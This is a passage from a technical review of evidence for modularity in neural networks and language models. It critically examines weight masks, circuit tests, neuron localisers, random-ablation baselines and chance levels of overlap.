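To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input signalled which one to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. Because the operation is identical, a network that avoided duplication would use the same weights for both pairs.

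The experiments used feedforward networks with layers of 2,000 neurons, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process their input over several steps. The table gives the percent accuracy on function A, then on function B. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Functions and network | Only A's weights | Without A's weights | Only B's weights | Without B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (A), multiplication (B), feedforward | 100 / 0 | 13 / 69 | 1 / 100 | 20 / 17 |
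| Addition (A), multiplication (B), LSTM | 100 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 100 | 1 / 2 |
| First pair (A), second pair (B), feedforward | 100 / 1 | 20 / 94 | 1 / 100 | 92 / 21 |
| First pair (A), second pair (B), LSTM | 100 / 1 | 2 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 99 / 2 |

In double addition, removing one pair's weights left accuracy on the other pair at 92% or more, so the networks had learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect shared weights. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the same numbers gave the hidden layers the same input from either pair. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

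Addition and multiplication were much less separate. In the LSTM, removing either operation's weights destroyed both. In the feedforward network, multiplication still partly worked without addition's weights, but removing multiplication's weights destroyed addition. The multiplication masks kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition masks, so part of the damage may reflect how much of the network was missing. Random masks matched for the number of weights removed from each layer would show how much, but Csordás and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They conclude that typical networks specialise but do not reuse modules, though their inverted masks support the lack of reuse better than the specialisation.

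The "only A's weights" and "only B's weights" columns look like perfect specialisation in every row, even for the LSTM whose two operations failed together. One reason is that a mask can disable one function even when the two aren't separate. When the feedforward network had only its addition weights, it added the numbers even if the input signalled multiplication. Training a mask only on additions doesn't reward keeping the weights that carry this signal. Losing them could make multiplication fail completely, even if the two operations shared all the weights that do the arithmetic.

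The same problem affects an experiment in which Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110, with little loss on other classes. They attribute this to weights that serve only one class. But a mask trained on nine classes also lowers its error by suppressing the tenth answer, which is never correct in its training data. The researchers kept the output layer's mask fixed to avoid cutting the class off directly, but changes in earlier layers could still suppress it.

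The weights a mask finds may not be the only ones that can do a job. The inverted masks in the table remove a pair's input and output weights, which would break that pair even if the hidden layers were intact. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the double-addition test with masks inverted only in the hidden layers. When the input and output layers kept only the weights that the full task required, the feedforward network scored 7% or 8% on the pair whose hidden weights were missing and just over 60% on the other. When those two layers kept all their weights, it scored around 90% on both pairs. The network apparently contained several subnetworks that could add the same pair, and the mask had found one of them.

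### Masks can solve tasks with random weights

Mask learning searches far more candidates than any clustering algorithm does, because a network with N weights has 2^N possible masks. One of these masks may therefore select a subnetwork that performs the function well, even if training never produced a module for it.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that removing weights can raise an untrained network's accuracy well above chance. They trained a copy of each network and used it only to decide which of the original random weights to keep. Keeping the weights that became large in training gave nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives 10% and random masks did no better. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also removed the weights that had changed sign in training. When they then replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign,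 accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. They therefore describe masking as a form of training.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for masks directly. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer and adjusted the scores to reduce the error. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, they found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet with fewer weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, used the method for translation. They made the model's layers by applying different masks to a single layer of random weights. With trained word embeddings, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark.

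Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good network. If there are S subnetworks, the chance that none of them is good enough is about

(1 − q)^S

This chance approaches zero as the network gets wider, because S grows very quickly with width. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so it is useful for intuition but not for estimating the chance in a particular network.

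Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks are already trained, so the easiest way to perform a function is to keep the weights that already perform it. To check this, they applied masks to only half of a network's layers. If masking had built a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except a large feedforward network trained on double addition, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the rest. This is good evidence that masks mostly preserve what a trained network does. But it doesn't show that the subnetwork is separate from other functions, because the weights for two entangled functions would also remain compatible with the rest of the network.

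### The same masks on untrained networks

A more direct check is to learn the same masks on untrained networks and see which results remain. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* for tasks that combine two simpler rules, which they call subroutines. In one task, a network has to pick the odd one out of four images. The other three show one shape inside another and touching it. The network might check "inside" and "touching" with separate weights, or it might match whole images to a stored template.

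Lepori and colleagues trained image networks (ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50) and a small language model (BERT-Small), then learned a mask for each subroutine. They tested each subnetwork on examples that depend on its own subroutine and on examples that depend on the other one. They then inverted the mask, which removes the subnetwork, and repeated the tests on the rest of the network. If the subroutines are separate, the subnetwork should do better on its own subroutine than on the other, and the rest of the network should show the reverse.

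The table counts the subroutines for which the difference between target and other examples was significant at the 0.05 level.

| Comparison | Subnetwork alone | Network without the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, compared with no difference | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Trained ResNet-50, compared with random ResNet-50 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Trained BERT-Small, compared with random BERT-Small | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

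Subnetworks of random networks also did better on their target subroutine. In ResNet-50, this advantage did not differ significantly from the advantage in trained networks for any subroutine. A subnetwork's own performance is therefore almost no evidence of a module in ResNet-50, and the evidence has to come from the ablation.

Ablating the subnetworks of random ResNet-50s left accuracy at chance on both kinds of examples, so mask learning did not produce the damage pattern expected of a module. However, this control is fairly easy to pass, because an untrained network presumably cannot do the full task before the ablation and so has little accuracy to lose.

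In random BERT-Small models, ablation often had the reverse effect, leaving the network better at the target subroutine than at the other one. This makes the comparison with random models easier to pass. For the subroutine that checks whether a verb is singular or plural, the ablation result in trained models did not differ significantly from zero but differed strongly from that in random models. It would be safer to count only subroutines that pass the comparisons with both zero and random models, which leaves three of six in ResNet-50 and three of four in BERT-Small. Both subroutines passed in only two of the five tasks, so only those two show the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues require.

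The search was also more thorough for the trained networks. For each trained network and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and first masked layer. They chose the combination that produced the subnetwork whose ablation best separated the subroutines on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks to keep the procedures comparable, but settings chosen for a trained network may not be the best ones for a random network.

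Testing whether the particular weights in the mask matter requires matched random masks on the trained network, which remove as many weights from each layer as the original mask does. Random networks or a repeated search would not show this. Random masks would damage a fragile subroutine more than a robust one, so they would show how much of the difference comes from fragility alone.

### How much two random masks overlap

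Low overlap between two masks is often presented as a sign of separate modules, but small masks hardly overlap even when they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose one mask keeps a share a of the weights, another keeps a share b, and the two are unrelated. A given weight is in both masks with probability ab, and in at least one of them with probability a + b − ab. For masks with many weights, the expected values are therefore very close to

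IoU = ab / (a + b − ab)

IoMin = ab / min(a, b) = max(a, b)

| Weights kept by the two masks | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | IoMin by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% and 38% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The last row has the same size ratio as the addition and multiplication masks of Csordás and colleagues. Even if the multiplication mask contained every addition weight, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. A low IoU between masks of such different sizes is therefore weak evidence of specialisation. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the size difference partly explains their low IoU and prefer to draw conclusions from changes in accuracy.

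Their results also show that overlap depends on spare capacity. Networks too small for their task shared more weights, and the amount of sharing kept changing as they made the networks larger. Whether two functions look entangled or separate can therefore depend on the size of the network.

The formula helps to interpret an overlap that Lepori and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 whose task combined "inside" with a rule about the number of shapes. They learned three masks for each subroutine and compared only the weights that all three had in common. Individual "inside" masks kept about 27% of the weights and "number" masks about 15%, so a random pair would have an IoU of about 0.11. But the "number" masks agreed poorly with one another. Their reported agreement implies that all three shared roughly 4% to 8% of the weights, which lowers the IoU expected by chance to between 0.04 and 0.07.

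The reported IoUs average 0.06 over the ten convolutional layers and are 0.24 and 0.32 in the next two. Lepori and colleagues call this overlap very low and see it as support for modularity, but unrelated masks would overlap about as much in the convolutional layers. This estimate is rough because the masks probably keep a different share of each layer. The ablations are still better evidence for this task, since both of its subroutines passed the ablation test.

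Two masks can also overlap more than chance predicts without sharing a function, because many weights in a trained network may serve no purpose. Suppose two masks each keep 10% of the weights, all from the same useful quarter of the network. Each mask then keeps 40% of the useful weights. If the two choices are otherwise unrelated, the IoU will be 0.25, almost five times the value in the table. Shuffling each mask within its layer, while preserving the number of weights it keeps from each neuron, would account for some of this overlap.

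A p-value is of little use here because the masks are so large. Two random masks the same sizes as the "inside" and "number" masks would share about 770,000 weights on average, with a standard deviation of only about 700. An overlap 1% larger than that average would be 11 standard deviations above it. Reporting where the IoU lies between its chance value and the value for two masks trained on the same function is more informative. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Csordás and colleagues found that retraining a mask gave an average IoU of 0.93.

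### Circuits and their three strict tests

Researchers studying language models usually look for circuits rather than masks over weights. A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph that supposedly carries out a task. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLP blocks (the feedforward parts of a transformer), and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other. The two approaches are closely related, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) lists learnable masks over edges or nodes as one of the main ways to search for circuits.

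To run a circuit alone, researchers must replace the signals on the edges outside it. They either set these signals to zero or use the signals from a corrupted input, in which they have changed the words that determine the answer. A circuit is faithful if its task score stays close to the full model's.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for circuits and applied them to six known examples. Four came from trained transformers:

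- The induction circuit continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text.
- The indirect object circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
- The greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a computer program.

The other two circuits were in transformers generated by Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer's weights. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes how often a symbol occurs. Because the compiler builds the circuits, researchers know exactly which edges belong to them.

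Three of the tests check whether a circuit is ideal. The equivalence test requires the circuit to score higher than the full model on half of the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points. It ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored slightly lower than the model on every input would fail as badly as a useless one.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that can detect curved as well as straight-line patterns, then shuffle the model's scores across inputs to build the baseline. If the circuit does all of the model's computation for the task, no relationship should remain.

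A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. To test for minimality, Shi and colleagues need a baseline for the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, but they don't know in advance which edges are unnecessary. They therefore add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and record how much the score changes when they remove one of its edges. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than this, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

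A circuit passes these tests when the evidence against it is too weak to reject it, so a circuit can pass more easily when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a faulty circuit would pass.

### Sufficiency and partial necessity

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of them. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, building each one by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it reached a chosen size. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 for researchers to conclude, at the 0.05 level, that it would beat more than 90% of random circuits in general.

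The table combines the results. For equivalence, it includes the share of inputs on which the circuit scored higher than the model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits it beats for sufficiency | Necessity against edges outside the circuit | Necessity against the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
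| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Disputed | 30% of the model | Pass | Fail |

The hard-coded Tracr circuits passed all three strict tests, which shows that a perfect circuit can pass. None of the circuits from trained transformers passed all three. The docstring entry is "disputed" because the study's main results and appendix conflict. The main results describe the circuit as minimal, but in the appendix fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones.

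The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because the test had little power. The circuit's dataset has only 40 sequences, and the measured relationship rounds to 0.001, the same as for the indirect object and docstring circuits, which failed.

A circuit that fails the minimality test can contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, without making either much less faithful. Both circuits still easily beat random circuits, so beating random circuits is weak evidence that every part of a circuit is necessary.

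### Easy and hard random circuits

A sufficiency test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger, because larger circuits are more likely to contain the whole real circuit. Random circuits as small as the real one will nearly always miss something essential, so beating them shows only that the real circuit is not an arbitrary collection of edges. Shi and colleagues point out that this overlap limits how strict the test should be. If 30% of the random circuits contain the real one, the test should not require it to beat more than 70% of them.

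The size of the real circuit also matters. If random circuits keep each of the model's edges independently with probability 0.9, they will contain all of a given 10-edge circuit about 35% of the time, but all of a given 100-edge circuit only about 0.003% of the time. A large circuit can therefore beat random circuits with 90% of the model's edges just because almost all of them are missing some of the large circuit's edges. The induction and docstring circuits are both small and come from toy models, so their lower figures in the table do not mean they are worse.

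Drawing the random circuits only from edges outside the real circuit makes the test for partial necessity too easy, as the equivalent choice does for groups of neurons. All four circuits from trained transformers passed this easier version.

Drawing random sets from the whole model, including the circuit, can make the test too hard. For example, a circuit might have 50 of a model's 1,000 edges, and losing any one of those 50 might destroy the ability. A random set of 50 edges will contain at least one of them about 92% of the time, and removing it will then do as much damage as removing the entire circuit. The circuit would fail the test even though each of its edges is essential. Something similar could explain the docstring circuit's failure. A study could distinguish this case from a circuit that does not matter by reporting how the damage from random sets varies with the number of circuit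 edges they contain.

The signals used to replace those of removed components can also distort the result. When the replacements came from corrupted inputs, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the complete model. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted inputs. Researchers should at least check whether a circuit still beats its baseline with both kinds of replacement.

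### Beating random circuits without being specific

A circuit can beat random circuits because it contains parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed most important. The task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples. Their random baseline had the same number of components of each type, drawn from outside the circuit.

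For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set. Li and Subramani then used a stricter baseline, the circuits of the other five tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of estimating importance. The random baseline therefore supports the claim that these components matter, but not that they form a circuit for that particular task.

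The circuits of different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Given how consistently the examples shared components, each circuit probably contained 9% to 18% of the model's components, so two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.05 to 0.10. The large overlap comes mainly from MLP blocks. In one Llama model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

This concentration also creates a problem for the random baseline. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, but they made up more than 90% of the circuits found by one of the two methods. A 20-component circuit with that makeup would leave at most 8 MLP blocks outside it, so a random set of 20 drawn from the remaining components would have to contain more attention heads than the circuit does. If MLP blocks matter more for all tasks, such a set is too easy to beat.

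Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, and nearly every pair of tasks had close to zero overlap. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so they account for little of what happens on any one input.

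### Whether there is only one circuit

Random circuits are also a poor way to find out whether another circuit would do equally well. A model might contain thousands of equally good circuits, but they would be such a tiny share of all possible circuits that 100 random draws would almost certainly miss them all and give the same p-value as if the circuit were unique.

In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) does this for networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Because the networks were tiny, the result shows that this ambiguity exists but not how common it is in language models.

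Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuit searches on the same task, using input words of different frequencies, returned circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation. It calls this pattern "phantom specialisation". Someone who looked only at the overlap between these circuits would wrongly conclude that the model handles rare and common words with separate modules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines seven choices that analysts have to make and also finds that the evidence for a circuit depends on them. But the resulting circuits in that study were not interchangeable, so at least some of them must have computed different things.

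Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with values from other inputs.

Finding alternative circuits requires repeating the search with different starting points, inputs and replacement methods. Researchers can then test whether the circuits are interchangeable by running each one on the inputs used to find the others. If they are interchangeable, their differences are not evidence of separate modules. Otherwise, the task may combine several functions, and each circuit needs its own baseline.

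## Testing neurons picked out by tasks in language models

Researchers can rank every unit in a model by its relevance to a task and keep the highest-ranked ones. A unit is one number in the model's internal activity, such as a neuron's activation. This method is simpler than a circuit search, which looks for connected paths through the model, because it ignores the connections between units. It produces a small set of units for each task, and these sets may overlap. Researchers then claim that a set matters for its task, or that related tasks share units and unrelated tasks do not.

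### Two ways of picking units

The first way to pick out units is to contrast two kinds of stimuli, which neuroscientists call a localiser. To find the brain's language regions, for example, they compare brain activity when people read sentences and when people read lists of nonsense words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to grammar in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It uses 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Its units are the numbers in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

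For every unit, they took the absolute activation at the last token of each sentence and compared the two kinds of sentence with Welch's t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average activation for one kind of sentence, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of sentences. The selected units are the 1% with the highest t. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 1,600 units each, so that is 768 units per phenomenon.

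The selection was reproducible. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran it separately on two halves of the sentences, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, almost exactly the 1% expected by chance.

These controls show that the units respond to the contrast, but the model may not use them. When the researchers removed each phenomenon's units, accuracy did not fall more for the phenomena with the most reproducible units.

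The second way, attribution patching, estimates how much each unit affects the answer. It needs two versions of a problem with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, scored each neuron by

(z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

where z is the neuron's activation on each version, and the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one changes with that activation. A neuron scores high only if it reacts to the difference between the versions and the answer depends on it. The method covers all neurons at once, but it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation. Researchers therefore check the result by actually changing the activations.

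Both methods always return a set, because some units must be in the top 1% even if none of them matters.

### Removing equally many random units

The usual control is to ablate the chosen units, ablate the same number of random units, and compare the damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units using half of the sentence pairs and tested the model on the other half, counting how often it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. They set the units to zero in the first three rows and to an average activation in the last.

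| Units removed | Loss from syntax units | Loss from random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 | 1.4 |

The syntax units look highly specialised when 0.5% of units are removed, but at 5%, removing random units does almost as much damage. Between 1% and 5%, the loss from removing syntax units only doubled, while the loss from removing random units grew more than sevenfold.

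One reason is that a larger set includes units with weaker responses. Another is that accuracy has a floor, since a model that guesses still gets about half of the pairs right. A third is probably that setting a number in the residual stream to zero erases everything earlier layers have written there. If a random 1% of units is spread over a model with 32 layers, about 28% of the positions in the stream are erased at least once on the way to the output. With 5% of units, about 81% are. Units that respond to grammar may lie in fewer layers or recur at the same positions, in which case zeroing them would erase less.

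The result at 5% is therefore poor evidence that the syntax units have no special role. It mainly shows that a comparison at a single size can be misleading. Matching the random units by layer, as in the tests on groups of neurons in image classifiers, would make the comparison fairer. Plotting both losses over a range of sizes would show where the two curves meet.

The averages also hide large differences between models. The loss from removing the top 1% of syntax units was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Gemma and Mistral account for 63% of the total loss, and the other five models lost 3.9 points on average.

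Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew four random sets. Four draws cannot give a p-value below 1/5 for one phenomenon in one model, so the evidence has to come from the pattern across phenomena and models.

### Outlier neurons and the choice of ablation

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object to using zero ablation to test neurons picked by a localiser. A few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model. If a localiser picks such outliers, setting them to zero will do far more damage than zeroing random neurons, whether or not the outliers have anything to do with the task. They direct this objection at earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who used a localiser to find a "language network"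 in language models.

A unit cannot top the list just because its activations are large, since multiplying them all by 20 leaves the t-statistic unchanged. The 1.03% overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found with shuffled labels is also reassuring, because a localiser that picked the same outliers regardless of the sentences would have given a much higher overlap. But an outlier that responds slightly and consistently to grammar can still be selected, and most of the damage from removing it could have nothing to do with grammar.

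*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* shows how easily removing selected neurons can do more harm than removing random ones, for reasons unrelated to a task. It looks for "keystone" neurons, which are highly active on four kinds of prompt and whose removal makes a model collapse. The table compares percent accuracy after several ways of removing the same number of neurons, 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,077 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

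| Neurons removed | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Random, all from one type of component (lowest of six) | 70.2 | 45.0 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
| Those with the largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing the random neurons from a single type of component, such as the part of the attention mechanism that computes keys, made little difference in most cases. Choosing neurons by the size of their weights had a much larger effect: in Qwen, removing them lowered the MMLU score by 30 points, compared with about 1 point for random neurons. This method ignores what the neurons do, yet the set it picks would easily pass the usual control as one that matters for answering exam questions.

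Ablating the keystone neurons did even more damage, so large weights do not fully explain their effect. However, matching each keystone neuron with a neuron of similar weight would be a more direct test.

Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so the damaged models that scored zero had probably stopped producing usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, all four benchmark scores fell to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. The neurons in that model may matter more for producing an answer in the required form than for identifying the correct answer.

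Changing the ablation method is another way to check for outlier effects. When the researchers set Llama's keystone neurons to their average activation instead of zero, the model collapsed just as completely. The choice mattered more for syntax units. With average values, the loss from ablating random units rose from 1.68 to 5.82 points, and the gap between syntax and random units shrank by about two thirds.

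That change may come from only two of the seven models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the replacement value as a single average over all units, which was almost zero in five of the models. In those five, using the average is practically the same as setting units to zero, so the higher loss from random units would have to come from GPT2-XL and Gemma, at roughly 14 points each. Separate results for each model would show whether it does.

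Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace an activation with its value on another input, because such values do occur in normal use.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They asked whether language models divide their work as the human brain does, with separate systems for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They assembled 46 tasks:

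- The 8 language tasks test grammar and word meaning, such as choosing "is" or "are".
- The 20 formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- The 9 physical tasks ask, for example, whether an object will float or sink.
- The 9 social tasks ask about emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms.

The tasks were assigned to domains based on what neuroscientists know about the brain's networks, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

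The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, Han and colleagues used only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions. They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons in the feedforward layers, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

The overlap, measured by IoU, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The ratio between the two was at least 3.5 in every model. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the four resulting clusters agreed well with the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. (This index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.)

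Each ablation tested neurons picked using one task on a second task. The model received the original version of a problem from the second task, but the chosen neurons were set to their activations on the alternative version. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

Han and colleagues report no ablation of random neurons. Their comparison across domains is stricter than a random control in one respect, because it uses the same number of neurons, selected by the same method for a real task. Removing neurons that matter for everything would damage performance in every domain, so such outliers cannot explain a difference between domains. A random ablation of this size would probably have been an easy control to beat. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, removing a random 0.1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons lowered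 its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 70.5%.

The results vary between domains. The table gives overlap in percent and loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
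| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The double dissociation that Saha and colleagues ask for is clearest for language. Removing the language neurons barely affects performance in the other domains, and removing the other domains' neurons barely affects performance in language. For social reasoning, neither difference in accuracy is significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

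Formal reasoning dominates the averages because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the loss within domains from 25.9 to 19.1 points, which is still far above the loss across domains.

The size of the loss also depends on the intervention. Replacing activations with those from the alternative version removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this caused a loss of 32.9 points within formal reasoning, compared with 8.0 when activations were replaced with average values and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points, respectively. Losses were larger within domains than across domains with all three methods, so the pattern is robust to the choice of method. However, the neurons are not indispensable to the task, although they carry much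 of the information about which answer is right.

### Overlap between domains is also far above chance

Han and colleagues describe the domains as relying on "largely distinct sets of neurons", but the 3.0% overlap between tasks in different domains needs a baseline too. For two unrelated sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons, the formula for random masks gives an expected IoU of 0.001² / (0.002 − 0.001²), or about 0.05%. Tasks in different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as expected by chance, and tasks in the same domain about 260 times as much.

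If each task has a set of 2,000 neurons, two random sets of that size share about 2. Two tasks from different domains share about 117, and two from the same domain share about 457.

As with masks, some of this sharing may occur because all the tasks use the same useful part of the model. To reach 3.0% by chance, each task's neurons would have to be drawn independently from a common pool of only 1.7% of the neurons. Either way, some neurons are useful in several domains, so the evidence supports a difference in degree between domains rather than separate sets of neurons.

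As with the syntax units, the contrast weakens as the sets grow.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The ablations follow the same trend. Ablating the top-ranked 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 points on other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The highest-ranked neurons seem to be the most specialised, with those below them more widely shared.

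### What shuffling the task labels tests

To test the difference in overlap, Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the domain labels among the 46 tasks 10,000 times. After each shuffle, they recalculated the average overlap within domains minus the average across domains. The p-value was below 0.0001, so essentially no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real domains did.

This permutation test keeps the model, the selected neurons and every pairwise overlap the same, and changes only which tasks are grouped together. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the domain labels carry information about which tasks share neurons. The test cannot show that the domains are separate, because adding a constant to every overlap would leave the p-value unchanged. It also does not measure whether the selected neurons matter more than others, which has to be tested with the ablations.

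The shuffled baseline also doesn't explain why tasks in a domain share neurons. Some tasks are variations on one another. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and several differ only in whether the sum has two or three numbers, or is written in digits or words. Shuffling separates these similar tasks, so almost any grouping that kept them together would beat most of the shuffles. Moving each family of similar tasks as a unit would give a stricter baseline, but would allow fewer rearrangements.

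Prompt format is another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which puts two solved examples before the question. Three of the social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If format matters, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do. They should still share the most with the other social tasks if domain matters more. Label shuffling alone cannot separate the two explanations. The close agreement among the six models cannot either, because they all received the same prompts.

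Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied three kinds of grammatical agreement in language models, such as matching a verb to its subject. The units for one kind overlapped by 15% to 23% with the units for the others, but by only 6% to 8% with units for other grammatical phenomena. This suggests that agreement is a real category for the models.

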